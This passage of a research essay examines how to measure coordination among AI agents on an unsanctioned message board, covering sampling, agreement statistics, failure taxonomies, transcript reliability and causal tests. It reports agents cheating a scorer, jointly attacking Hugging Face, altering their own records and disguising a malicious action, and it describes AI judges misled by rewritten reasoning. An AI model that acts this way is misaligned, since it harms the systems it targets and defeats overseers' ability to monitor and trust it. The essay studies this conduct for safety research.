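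Wijk and colleagues also tried a measure that does not depend on style. They had an AI model find messages that other agents had read and rate from 1 to 5 how much each message changed what each reader did. They squared the ratings, so that a 5 counted for 25 and a 2 for 4. By this measure, the most important post on the board was a bundle of code. The ratings are only as reliable as the model that made them, but it is plausible that a working tool changed more agents' plans than any order did.

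### Two requests for a veto

Messages that use the same vocabulary can receive different scores, as two episodes from the July board show. In each, an agent announced what it was going to do and gave the others a chance to veto it.

The first concerns a file that a team had placed in a shared store as part of an attempt to cheat the test. Wijk and colleagues refer to each member by a letter. B owned the file, and the others were not supposed to write to it. The file disappeared, and B seemed unresponsive.

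D, another member of the team, seems to have had a copy of its own. It thought of contacting A or E and reasoned that the team needed a threshold for deciding. In the meantime, it tested its copy. It was reluctant to break the rule about who could write to the store, and asked itself, "Is violating single writer worse than missing?" D then looked for a precedent and recalled that C had once waited before restoring an approved file in an emergency. It decided to do the same. It announced a countdown, received no veto and uploaded its copy.

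When B returned, it thanked D for taking over. Its message also contained `I_HOLD_writes`, which could mean either that B would hold off on writing to the store or that it was taking back the right to do so. The published excerpt doesn't show which it meant, so anyone scoring the episode should record the uncertainty rather than choose the more impressive reading.

In the other episode, an agent posted a higher-stakes proposal and said it would go ahead unless another agent vetoed it. It allowed about 40 seconds. Nobody replied in that time, so the agent noted that there had been no veto and went ahead.

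D clearly noticed the dependencies, since it knew that the team needed the file and that two agents writing to the store could interfere with each other. It kept to the procedure it had announced. It also followed a practice it had learned from C, which is some evidence of a convention spreading. B's reply shows that the owner understood and accepted what had happened. The episode involved no delegation, so that mark gets "no opportunity".

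The agent that waited 40 seconds also earns some credit, because it recognised that others might have a reason to object and waited as long as it had promised. But its request did not fit its receivers, who could hardly have read the proposal, thought about it and answered in that time. The agent therefore learned almost nothing about whether anyone disagreed when nobody objected. On 9 July, an agent took about six minutes to answer another's urgent question (17:04 to 17:10), though one exchange can't establish how fast agents usually replied.

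A program that looked for words such as "veto" would give both agents the same score.

D's score is uncertain because Wijk and colleagues do not give the length of its countdown. If D also waited only 40 seconds, its request deserves no more credit than the other agent's. Either way, D tested the copy and looked for a precedent, and the owner accepted its action afterwards. Much of this appears only in D's reasoning, since the message log contains just a countdown, an upload and a thank-you note.

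### Which episodes to read

The investigators picked these two episodes as illustrations, so the episodes don't show whether agents on the board usually behaved like D. Finding that out would require a random sample.

Random sampling is especially important for the July board because the board is so large. Suppose that one message in 1,000 looks brilliant by chance. Of the board's roughly 63,000 messages with recognisable content, about 63 would then look brilliant, more than enough to fill an article with genuine but unrepresentative quotations. A random sample of 200 messages would contain no brilliant ones about 82% of the time (0.999²⁰⁰) and would give a much better idea of what the board was like.

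To study shared files, the researcher could list every HOLD on the board, choose 100 at random, and trace what happened after each one. The list has to include holds that nobody answered, or the agents will look more obedient than they were. The researcher also has to decide whether to sample messages or agents. Busy agents wrote far more than others, so a random sample of messages would reflect their behavior more than a typical agent's.

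Researchers should publish every result from the labelled sample, including how many holds agents respected, ignored or never saw. They can also use striking cases as illustrations. In their follow-up to the automated searches, Wijk and colleagues had analysis agents read both the highest-rated examples and random ones. The highest-rated examples show what the most unusual behaviour looked like, but estimating how common a behaviour was requires the random ones.

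Even a random sample leaves uncertainty. Assignments from PHASEONE[big] had directly or indirectly reached 9 of the 30 runs that Wijk and colleagues sampled, or 30%. Another 30 runs might easily have given 6 or 12. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty for a proportion, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the proportion in the sample, n is the sample size, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.3 and n = 30, the interval is (0.364 ± 0.176) / 1.128, or about 17% to 48%. In a group of about 1,200 agents, that is roughly 200 to 575 agents. The finding supports the claim that PHASEONE[big] reached a substantial part of the board, but it is too imprecise to distinguish a fifth of the agents from almost half. Estimating the proportion to within about five percentage points would have required about 320 runs.

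The interval accounts only for sampling error and assumes that the investigators labelled all 30 runs correctly and drew them from the whole group. Wijk and colleagues don't say which set of transcripts the 30 came from. OpenAI had chosen most of their earlier set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion. If the 30 came from that set, their agents may have been more involved in joint projects than the average agent.

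### Blind labels and agreement

Readers should label the sample without knowing what result the researcher hopes for. If the aim is to compare agents with people, they also shouldn't know whether an agent or a person wrote each message. This is hard for the July board, since no human team writes in capitals and underscores with "zz" at the front. The researcher could have all the messages rewritten as plain sentences, but whoever rewrites them may turn a muddled message into a clear one. A second person could independently rewrite some of the same messages to see how much this matters.

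Readers should also score a decision before they learn how it turned out. Someone who knows that B thanked D will find it easy to see good judgement in the countdown. The researcher can prevent this by showing the episode only up to the decision, then revealing the rest after the readers have written down their scores.

The next question is how far the readers agree. Suppose that two people each label 200 messages as "coordination" or "other":

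| | Reader 2: coordination | Reader 2: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1: coordination | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| Reader 1: other | 15 | 140 | 155 |
| Total | 45 | 155 | 200 |

They agree on 170 of the 200 messages, so their raw agreement is 0.85. This sounds good, but most messages are "other", and two people who mostly write "other" will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

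κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Each reader labeled 45 of the 200 messages, or 22.5%, as "coordination". If they had assigned labels at random in these proportions, both would have chosen "coordination" 0.225² = 5.1% of the time and "other" 0.775² = 60.1% of the time. pₑ is therefore about 0.651, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.651) / (1 − 0.651), or about 0.57. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

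The table also shows that at least one reader saw coordination in 60 messages, but both saw it in only 30 of them. Each reader labeled 22.5% of messages as coordination, so reporting only that figure would hide their disagreement about which messages qualify.

The rarer a label is, the more raw agreement overstates how reliably coders apply it. In the 120 clinical conversations that Yang and colleagues used for testing, human coders gave a communication label to 854 turns and "None" to 40,271. Someone who labeled every turn "None" would agree with them on 97.9% of turns, with a kappa of 0. According to the same paper, raw agreement between people in such studies is typically 75–90%, but that range is hard to interpret without knowing how common the labels were.

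Kappa depends on how the messages are divided between the two categories. If the two readers had still disagreed on 15 messages in each direction but agreed on 85 of each kind, raw agreement would still be 0.85, but kappa would rise to 0.70. Researchers should therefore publish the whole table as well as kappa. They should calculate both before the readers discuss their differences. High agreement also doesn't prove that a scheme measures the right thing. Two readers who looked only for the word HOLD would agree almost perfectly but learn very little about sophistication.

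### A tested scheme for failures

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) built and tested a scheme for classifying the ways groups of agents fail. They wanted to understand why such groups often do little better than single agents on standard tests. Six expert annotators took part, and the categories came from a close reading of 150 traces, or records of whole runs. To check the definitions, annotators held three rounds in which they independently labelled five traces, compared their labels and revised the scheme.

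The result is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which has 14 types of failure in three categories. Cemri and colleagues then used an AI annotator to apply it to 1,642 traces from seven frameworks (software packages for building groups of agents). The percentages below are shares of all failures found.

| Category | Types of failure |
|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Disobeying the task specification (11.8%); disobeying the role specification (1.5%); repeating steps (15.7%); losing the conversation history (2.8%); not knowing when to stop (12.4%) |
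| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Restarting the conversation (2.2%); failing to ask for clarification (6.8%); drifting from the task (7.4%); withholding information (0.85%); ignoring another agent's input (1.9%); acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%) |
| Task verification (23.5%) | Stopping too early (6.2%); checking incompletely or not at all (8.2%); checking incorrectly (9.1%) |

Few of these failures are easy to see in a message log. The failures most directly about communication, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, together make up less than 3% of the total. Repeating steps is the most common failure, but a reader usually needs a record of actions to notice it. Someone with only the messages could easily conclude that a group was working well when it was repeating steps. To see that an agent acted against its own reasoning, a reader needs a record of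 that reasoning too.

The annotators reached an average kappa of 0.88, which is high, but they had helped to shape the definitions and had discussed their disagreements. Each also made only 70 yes-or-no decisions, covering 14 types of failure in each of five traces. Cemri and colleagues report a kappa of 0.79 for systems they had not used to build the scheme, which is a better guide to how it would work elsewhere. Their AI annotator reached 0.77 against human labels with worked examples and 0.58 without them, so the written definitions left out some of what the human experts knew.

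MAST changed between versions. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a survey, describes an early version with five frameworks and 150 tasks. That version already had 14 types of failure, but its categories had different names. The survey also reports that clearer roles and better orchestration were not enough to solve the problems. The version presented at NeurIPS as *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* includes a public dataset of more than 1,600 labelled traces, so others can check how the labels were applied.

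The scheme of 14 failures describes what went wrong after the fact. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) objects that an engineer cannot tell from a system's design which of these failures it is most likely to show. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tools for testing groups of agents, found that about 75% of failures gave no error signal and produced a plausible but unusable answer. It also found that AI judges given the same definitions and inputs can disagree about detailed failure labels.

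Readers can also agree on labels when a scheme misses some kinds of error. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* tested how much its own taxonomy covered. People first described errors in their own words, and 93.4% of the errors they identified fitted one of the detailed labels. When annotators could see the taxonomy, their agreement was 0.73 for detailed labels and 0.82 for broader ones. These are Jaccard scores, which divide the number of labels both readers gave by the number at least one of them gave. In the example with 200 messages, the Jaccard score for "coordination" is 30 / 60, or 0.5. Jaccard scores are not corrected for chance agreement, so the 0.82 is not directly comparable with MAST's 0.88.

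MAST would cover some of the failures on the July board. Ignoring a hold would count as ignoring another agent's input, and acting on a signature without verifying it would count as skipping a check. But D's careful takeover would get no credit, because MAST has no labels for good work. A deeper problem is that MAST assesses agents by the task their designers set, and OpenAI had meant the July agents to work alone. Joining the board at all could therefore count as disobeying the task specification, however well the agents then worked together.

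## How far can the records and their readers be trusted?

Anyone who scores the July messages depends on several earlier steps, any of which could make the coordination look better or worse than it was. OpenAI's systems recorded the runs, and OpenAI chose which transcripts to share. An AI model read them and picked out passages, and the three investigators checked some of those passages. OpenAI could then remove material before publication.

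Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They worked with about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis, worth roughly $400,000, but did not pay them.

### Which transcripts they saw

On their first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems.

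To see how much was missing from the set, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they found the writers of only three of those. OpenAI later found the writers of six, then repeated the test with about 300 messages and traced a quarter of them. The set seems to have held roughly 30% of the activity related to the attack. It did not include the agent that first posted a signed message, so what is known about how signing began comes from that agent's messages and from the agents that read them.

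For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. The transcripts came from a simple text search for ExploitGym agents that had used the board between 7 and 13 July. The investigators again drew 100 messages at random. This time an analysis agent found the exact action that produced each of 93 messages and probably identified the source of six more.

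Wijk and colleagues conclude that agents in their dataset produced "well over 95%" of the board's activity. If all 99 identifications are right, the Wilson interval runs from about 94.6% to 99.8%, so the sample alone doesn't quite justify "well over", but coverage was far better than before.

| Records | How OpenAI selected them | What they can support | What they cannot support |
|---|---|---|---|
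| About 285 transcripts | Signs of intrusion | Particular agents acted or reasoned in a certain way | How common this was on the board |
| 1,196 transcripts | Use of the board, 7–13 July | Roughly how common a behaviour was among agents that used the board | How often agents coordinate when they have the chance |
| 1.2 million board entries | Every entry beginning with "zz" | What agents wrote to one another there | Why they wrote it, or what readers did next |

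The larger set contains only agents that had used the board, because the search looked for those agents. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most are missing from the set. Nobody can tell from the set how many of the others noticed the board and ignored it, or whether the agents that joined were unusual. The set is therefore good evidence of how the group worked, but not of how readily such agents form groups.

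Some published findings still rest on the smaller set. For example, the investigators searched 10 to 30 of the early transcripts to check whether agents understood that they were doing something unintended. Wijk and colleagues also looked almost entirely at one week, which limits what the data can show, since agents had used unsanctioned boards since May. They noticed that after 13 July another wave of agents took up signed messages from the July group, but they did not investigate it. Studying that wave might have shown whether a convention could outlast the agents that started it.

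### Gaps in the record

Most transcripts are missing a small part of the agent's activity. The resets that wiped agents' recent memories also wiped the matching part of the transcript, and some transcripts stop early for unknown reasons. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The gaps may not be random, because agents sometimes crashed their own runs while experimenting, which cut off the transcript just when a reader would want to know what happened.

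Agents had also altered the record in about 7% of the transcripts. These changes appear to have been only small tests, but an early search for deception missed them, and subtler changes could have gone unnoticed.

Some of the agents' communication took place outside the main board, but OpenAI estimates that the board captured at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through the same software service. Agents also exchanged files outside that service, though the investigators' searches suggest that these exchanges were a small share of the total.

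The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, but showing that one agent copied another requires knowing which acted first. The investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. To test the method, they hid each of about 139,000 known times in turn and estimated it from the others. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, though the worst was about nine hours off. The real task is harder than this test because known times tend to cluster. An order of events that depends on a few minutes is therefore usually right, but it needs support from what the agents wrote.

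### Paraphrase and redaction

The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 quoted passages, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. Angle brackets inside the paraphrases show where the investigators were unsure what the agent meant. They left out one passage because even a paraphrase would have given a false sense of precision.

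The investigators' paraphrasing probably makes the agents sound more articulate. D, the agent that restored a missing file for its team, wrote "No B. This is concerning. Could contact A/E", while the paraphrased agents mostly think in complete sentences, such as "They haven't made an inbox, I can send a top-level message as usual." A paraphrase can show roughly what an agent was considering, but not how clearly the agent expressed itself.

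OpenAI could also remove any non-public information. It withheld the size of agents' budgets, how often their environments reset, and some details of how it trained the main model. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But the budgets would matter for comparing the group with a single agent given the same total resources, and for judging how much an agent gave up when it risked its own task for the others.

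OpenAI also commented on the draft's emphasis and tone. The investigators acknowledge that they made some judgement calls with the aim of keeping companies willing to invite outsiders in, but they stand by their claims. The Indian Express's *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* points out that OpenAI dictated the terms of the investigation and limited its scope. But OpenAI twice invited the investigators back and gave them a much more complete set of transcripts after they complained of gaps.

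AI companies that took part in an earlier exercise, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), could also redact any non-public information about themselves. METR explicitly noted a redaction only when it considered the removed material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

### Why AI agents did most of the reading

If the 1,300 transcripts averaged two million tokens each, they contained about two billion words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 65 years of full-time work to read them. The investigators say that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had.

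The investigators used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to search every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour. For each stretch of a transcript, the model listed the most relevant or interesting entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read a selection of these entries, sometimes sent helpers back to the full transcripts, and wrote its conclusions. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators also read many board messages and parts of many transcripts themselves, but an analysis agent had usually chosen those parts. Published anecdotes are therefore likely to be ones that a model had already flagged as interesting.

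The analysis agents made some basic mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that considered alerting humans returned ten hits, of which only three to six were real. The investigators also built a database of messages from the analysis agents' notes. It contained about 110,000 messages, well above the count from the board itself. They suspect that agents had tried and failed to post many of the extra messages.

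These errors can be corrected once someone finds them, but a tendency to take the agents' side is harder to correct because it affects which anecdotes people see and how they understand them. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol would often "uncritically adopt the perspective" of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Wijk told The Indian Express that the main problem with the AI analysis was that "it was very credulous". In one case, an agent had described a malicious action in deliberately harmless-sounding terms, and the analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent reviewed the case for the investigators and suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents on the board had approved the action.

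The investigators were concerned that the summaries might "exaggerate the impressiveness and coordination of agent activities". This is a serious risk on the July board, where the agents talk of teams and deadlines. An analysis agent that takes this talk at face value will describe a well-run organisation even if the agents missed their deadlines.

Sol was also under investigation itself, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. The investigators did not notice it lying in its analysis, but they are not confident they would have. One of them half-seriously called the work a "slop-vestigation". Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time but thinks this will probably change with future models.

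A reader that runs on the same model as the writer may be a poor judge, even if it is honest. Sol may have shared much of the context that let the agents understand one another's short messages, and so may have thought the messages were clearer than they were.

Different instructions improved the results somewhat. Still, Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. That fits METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), which found AI agents much weaker at strategic judgement and at modelling adversaries than at software work whose results are easy to verify. A sceptical reader has to consider whether the writer is mistaken or misleading, which takes some of the same judgement.

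### How well models read transcripts in other studies

Language models can agree closely with people when the question is narrow. *WorldBench* (2026), a test of agents in several languages, uses AI judges to decide whether agents' emails and notes are acceptable. Three different judges agreed with one another on 94.1% of the items. They also ranked the agents in the same order as a human reference based on 400 items, each labelled twice. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (2026), an AI judge rated conversation quality minute by minute on a scale from 1 to 5. On average, its scores differed from the mean human rating by less than half a point.

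Long agent runs are harder to read, because the important evidence may be a few lines among thousands. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) built AI scanners to find flaws in tests of agents, such as broken tools or answers the agent could look up. They developed the scanners on one set of transcripts, then compared the final versions' results with human labels on 742 others. The scanners found real flaws in five widely used tests but missed some cases, and their performance varied substantially with the test, the type of flaw and the model used as the scanner. The human labellers could see the scanners' output, which may have increased their agreement with it.

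The same study shows how a reader's misses affect claims that something did not happen. Suppose that a behaviour occurs in a fraction v of transcripts and that the reader notices a fraction s of those cases. The chance of finding nothing in n transcripts is

(1 − vs)ⁿ

If a behaviour occurs in 5% of transcripts and a scanner detects half the cases, it must scan about 120 transcripts to bring the chance of missing every case below 5%. A person who notices 80% of cases needs to read only about 75. With 1,300 transcripts, the July investigators could be fairly confident of detecting common behaviours even with a mediocre scanner, but not rare ones. If only three transcripts contained some behaviour and the scanner had a 50% chance of detecting each, it would miss all three one time in eight.

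A simple remedy is to have several models read the same transcript, though Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) warn in *Transect* that agreement between AI judges shows only that they are consistent. Checking whether they are right usually requires labels that a human expert has checked. Analysts also choose the judge, its instructions and the unit of text to label, and even reasonable choices can together make the result impossible for others to reproduce.

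*Transect* is a tool that links each label to the place in the transcript it came from, so a person can check it. Pilditch and colleagues tried it on a research project in which a lead agent had started 79 sub-agents, which produced 89% of the run's roughly 13 million tokens. They caution that the tool's standard labels for sub-agents are based on the lead's instructions, and that a sub-agent may have done something else. The same caution applies to assignments on the July board.

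AI judges can also have biases that more reading will not remove. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists some that arise in judging agents' runs, such as preferring the longer run even when the extra steps add nothing. It proposes testing for them by damaging a good run in a known way and checking whether the judge prefers the original. Investigators could test analysis agents similarly, by removing the replies from an exchange on the board and checking whether the analysis agent still describes it as good teamwork.

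Such checks matter because the field is young. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a practical guide, says that much of what its authors know comes from informal experiments and anecdotal experience. It also says that which patterns in a transcript predict the outcomes people care about is still an open question.

Still, machine readers find things that people would probably miss. Mohl and colleagues report that their human reviewers would have found some of the flaws difficult or impossible to identify without help. They also describe an audit of 6,390 transcripts in which automated reading revealed that one model had refused about 30% of its tasks. The model entered its refusals through the tool for submitting answers, so they would have looked like failed attempts from the score alone. Models are most useful for finding passages for people to check, but the July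 investigators often lacked the time to check them.

### What an agent's reasoning can show

The July transcripts include the agents' chains of thought, which a message log lacks. But a chain of thought is also text a model produced, and it may leave out what led to an action.

A reader can at least check whether the reasoning fits what the agent did. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) describes an AI scanner that compares a model's written reasoning with its final answer. The scanner's instructions exclude ideas that the model considered and then dropped, since these are a normal part of thinking a problem through. The scanner can flag a model that argues for one answer and gives another. It cannot show that the stated reasons were the real ones, because reasoning can match an answer and still omit what decided it.

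To find out whether a model's stated reasoning includes what caused its answer, a researcher has to change the suspected cause and run the model again. For example, the researcher might add a hint to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer but doesn't appear in the reasoning, the reasoning omits a cause of the answer.

Persuasive reasoning can also mislead the reader about what happened. In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), researchers rewrote the reasoning in 800 runs by web-browsing agents without changing what the agents did or saw. This raised AI judges' false positive rates (how often they accepted failed runs) by up to 90%. Invented signs of progress misled the judges more than changes of style did. Giving the judges better instructions and more computing time helped but did not solve the problem. This resembles the credulity Wijk described, and suggests that an analysis agent should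 judge an episode from the actions alone before reading the reasoning.

The July agents probably did not write their reasoning for an audience. They aimed to deceive the scorer, but they did not seem inclined to manipulate their chains of thought, and a search of all the transcripts found no evidence that they had tried. Wijk and colleagues suggest that training may have taught them not to worry about a scorer reading their thoughts. This is some reason to treat the chains of thought as candid, though they could still be incomplete.

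KAM1196A, the agent that hesitated to risk its task, gave fairness as one reason for going ahead. Its decision may have come from fairness, the other agent's appeal, or a habit of cooperating learned in training. To tell these apart, investigators would need to run the same model again without the appeal and examine how OpenAI had trained it. METR had asked for this kind of access in July, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. But OpenAI had deactivated the main model after the incident, and the investigators could not run it.

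## How can one tell whether messages changed what agents did?

A message can be fluent, relevant and true without changing anything that happens afterwards. The receiver may not read it, may already know its contents, or may have been about to do the same thing anyway.

Fluent writing makes it easy to overlook whether messages changed what agents did, because an agent can thank a colleague, lay out a plan and promise to report back even if no other message affects what it does next. Researchers had the same problem with much simpler agents and developed a way to study it.

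### Signalling without listening

In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019), Lowe, Foerster and colleagues studied small neural networks that learned to play games by trial and error. The networks could send each other symbols that had no meaning at the start. When such symbols began to match what the sender saw or did, other researchers had often taken this as a sign of communication. Lowe and colleagues separated two things that communication requires.

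An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. For example, it might send one symbol mostly before turning left and another mostly before turning right. An agent shows positive listening if a message from another agent changes its behaviour. If π(o, m) is the receiver's behaviour after observation o and message m, positive listening means that for at least one message

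‖π(o, m) − π(o, 0)‖ > 0

where 0 is a blank message and the bars measure the distance between the courses of action the receiver would be expected to take. Lowe and colleagues call their definitions very loose, since most agents that can communicate will satisfy them to some degree. The useful question is how strongly an agent signals or listens.

The experiment in the paper shows that agents can signal even when no one listens. In every round, two agents saw a new table of random payoffs, which gave each agent's reward for every combination of their actions. Their interests partly overlapped. The agents took turns sending one symbol each, then acted at the same time. The smallest version had two actions and four symbols.

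Lowe and colleagues changed the messages between trained agents and looked at how the receiver's choice changed. The message made practically no difference in about 89% of the smallest games and in 98% or more of the larger ones. Yet one of the agents clearly signalled what it was about to do, so a reader of the log could easily have concluded that it was announcing its plans to let the other respond.

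They also trained new agents with each message replaced by a random symbol before the other agent saw it, so the messages could not have helped anyone. Yet the link between an agent's messages and its own actions was about as strong as before (0.198 against 0.202, on a scale where random messages score about 0), and the agents earned about the same rewards.

The signals were a by-product of how the researchers had built the agents. The same network layers produced both the action and the message. During training, these layers learned to separate situations by the action each called for, so the messages differed by action too. When the researchers used separate networks for messages and actions, the link between the two fell to 0.028. The receiver also had little need for the messages, since the payoff table alone predicted what the other agent would do almost as well.

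Lowe and colleagues suspect that this could happen wherever an agent's actions and messages come from shared layers, though they do not claim it will be common. Language-model agents use one network for both. An agent that has just decided to test a file will easily write that it is testing the file, whether or not anyone needs to know.

### Measuring causal influence

Listening is hard to detect by observation alone. Suppose a sender always announces its next action truthfully and the receiver always chooses the best response. If the payoffs change every round, the best response to the same announcement will sometimes be A and sometimes B. Over many rounds, the messages and responses will look unrelated, although the receiver uses every message. Observers can also see influence where there was none. If two agents read the same error notice, and one writes "stop" before both stop, the second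 may seem to have obeyed the first when it was responding to the notice.

An experimenter can avoid both mistakes by holding the situation fixed and choosing the message. Lowe and colleagues call the resulting measure the causal influence of communication, a name they took from another group that developed a variant at the same time. It is the mutual information between the message M, which the experimenter sets, and the receiver's next action A:

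I(M; A) = Σₘ p(m) Σₐ p(a | m) log₂ [p(a | m) / p(a)]

Here p(m) is how often the experimenter sends message m, p(a | m) is how often the receiver takes action a after getting m, and p(a) is how often it takes a overall. The result measures, in bits, how much knowing the message reduces uncertainty about the action.

For example, suppose an agent can either upload a file (action A) or wait. In half of the runs the experimenter shows it "go ahead", and in the other half "hold". It uploads the file with probability 0.9 after the first message and 0.2 after the second, so it does so with probability 0.55 overall. For an action with probability p, the uncertainty is

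H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Without knowing the message, the uncertainty is H(0.55), or about 0.993 bits. With the message known, it is the average of H(0.9) ≈ 0.469 and H(0.2) ≈ 0.722, or about 0.595. The difference is about 0.40 bits. An agent that uploads the file with probability 0.55 after either message scores 0, and an agent that always obeys scores 1. (The values that Lowe and colleagues publish are on a different scale, where a message with no effect scores 1.386 in the smallest game.)

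A high score doesn't mean the message helped. An agent that did the reverse of what it was told, uploading with probability 0.2 after "go ahead" and 0.9 after "hold", would also score 0.40. False alarms can be very influential, as when agents on the July board hurried their plans because one of them had wrongly predicted a wave of resets.

The measure also covers only the receiver's next action. This was enough for a game that ended after one move, but an agent that runs for days may act on a message hours later. Lowe and colleagues suggest testing a small sample of messages and following the receivers for a fixed period. With language-model agents, an experimenter has to choose which alternative messages to compare with the original, since there is no short list of possible messages. Comparing "hold" with a blank message may give a very different score from comparing it with "go ahead".

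Small experiments overestimate influence. If an agent ignores its messages, its actions will still differ a little by chance between the two sets of runs. With N runs in total, r messages and c possible actions, the average score from chance alone is roughly (r − 1)(c − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits. Ten runs with each of two messages give about 0.04 bits with two possible actions and about 0.14 with five. The experimenter can check for this by randomly reassigning the message labels among the runs and recalculating the score.

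Later researchers kept the distinction between signalling and listening but disagreed about how strict the test for listening should be. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey, repeats the warning that a receiver may ignore even very informative messages. *Emergent Communication with World Models* (2020) used causal influence as part of its evidence that a receiver was listening. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead trained a program to predict an agent's actions from the messages it had received. This method is easier because it doesn't require altering messages, but it cannot rule out that something else caused both the message and the action.

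*Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening "a relatively weak demand" and adds stricter versions. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey, uses a broader definition, under which an agent that considers a message and then rejects it has still listened. The broader definition suits agents with a chain of thought, because a reader can sometimes see an agent consider an objection and overrule it. But under this definition, "the agents listened to one another" doesn't imply that any of them changed what they did, so a study needs to state which definition it uses.

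### Altering a group's messages

Causal influence concerns one receiver at a time. To find out whether messages helped a whole group, researchers can rerun the group with its messages removed or altered, a form of ablation. They can use four versions of this test to answer different questions.

| Test | What changes | What stays the same | What a worse result suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Agents receive no messages | Task, tools and budget | The group relied on its messages in some way |
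| Shuffling | Agents receive messages from another moment or another group | Number, length and style of messages | The content of the messages mattered |
| Delay | Messages arrive late | Wording and sender | The timing mattered |
| Swapped sender | Messages carry another agent's name | Wording and timing | It mattered who sent them |

The simplest test is to remove the messages and see whether the agents do worse, but the result is easy to misread. Lowe and colleagues warn that neural networks are sensitive to unfamiliar input, so an agent may fail when its messages disappear even if they never contained anything useful. They recommend training agents from scratch with and without a channel. For language-model agents, the nearest equivalent is probably to start new groups that have no channel and whose instructions don't mention one. Otherwise, an agent told to wait for approval may wait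 until its budget runs out, and the group will fail because it waited, not because it lacked information.

Agents may have acted on messages even if they do just as well without them, because they can often reach the same result another way, such as through a convention they already share.

Shuffling the messages is a better test of whether their content matters. If a group completes 60% of its tasks normally, 58% with shuffled messages and 35% in silence, the agents apparently need something to read, but its content hardly matters. Perhaps any message prompts them to check their work. Random messages can also help if all the agents see the same ones, much as a traffic light helps drivers take turns although its colour contains no information about the cars.

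The shuffled messages should come from groups working on the same task, because agents will probably disregard a message about an unrelated program. Even then, shuffling both removes true information and adds false information. Comparing the result with a run without messages helps separate these effects. A group that does worse with shuffled messages than with none probably believes them.

One can distinguish messages that coordinate actions from messages that share knowledge by delaying them. A request to hold off on changing a file is useless once the file has changed, while a useful program is usually still useful an hour later. If delaying a group's messages by an hour makes no difference, the agents may be sharing knowledge rather than coordinating their actions.

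The swapped-sender test is useful when an agent seems to be in charge, as PHASEONE[big] did on the July board. If the others had taken up the same assignments just as readily from an unknown agent, the requests would have mattered more than the sender's authority.

Nobody could run these tests on the July agents, because OpenAI had deactivated the main model. But the transcripts show that some agents acted on information they could have got only from others. An agent stopped running once it submitted its work, so it could never see how the scorer handled the submission. Wijk and colleagues describe how one agent set up an automatic alert before submitting, which revealed part of how the scorer ran. Later agents used this information to aim their own alerts more precisely, which they could hardly have done without reading the board.

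Timing can also be informative. On 11 July, one agent posted a way into Hugging Face's systems and another confirmed that it worked. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose rapidly from about 20% to over 90%. Hundreds of agents had been working on other things, and their switch is hard to explain if they weren't reading one another's posts. But the rise doesn't show which posts persuaded them, or how many agents would have joined if, say, the second agent hadn't confirmed the discovery.

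### Cicero

A group's success is a poor measure of its communication if it could also have succeeded through good decisions. Cicero, a system that Meta presented in 2022, is an example. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously. Its success against people could have come from choosing good moves rather than from persuasion, even though persuasion seems important in a game where players can break their promises.

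In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) confirmed that Cicero could win most of its games but concluded that it had not mastered communication and persuasion. In their view, mastery would require a system to keep its messages consistent with its moves, discuss everything from tactics to alliances, and use messages to persuade, deceive and negotiate. They considered people still better than AI in these areas.

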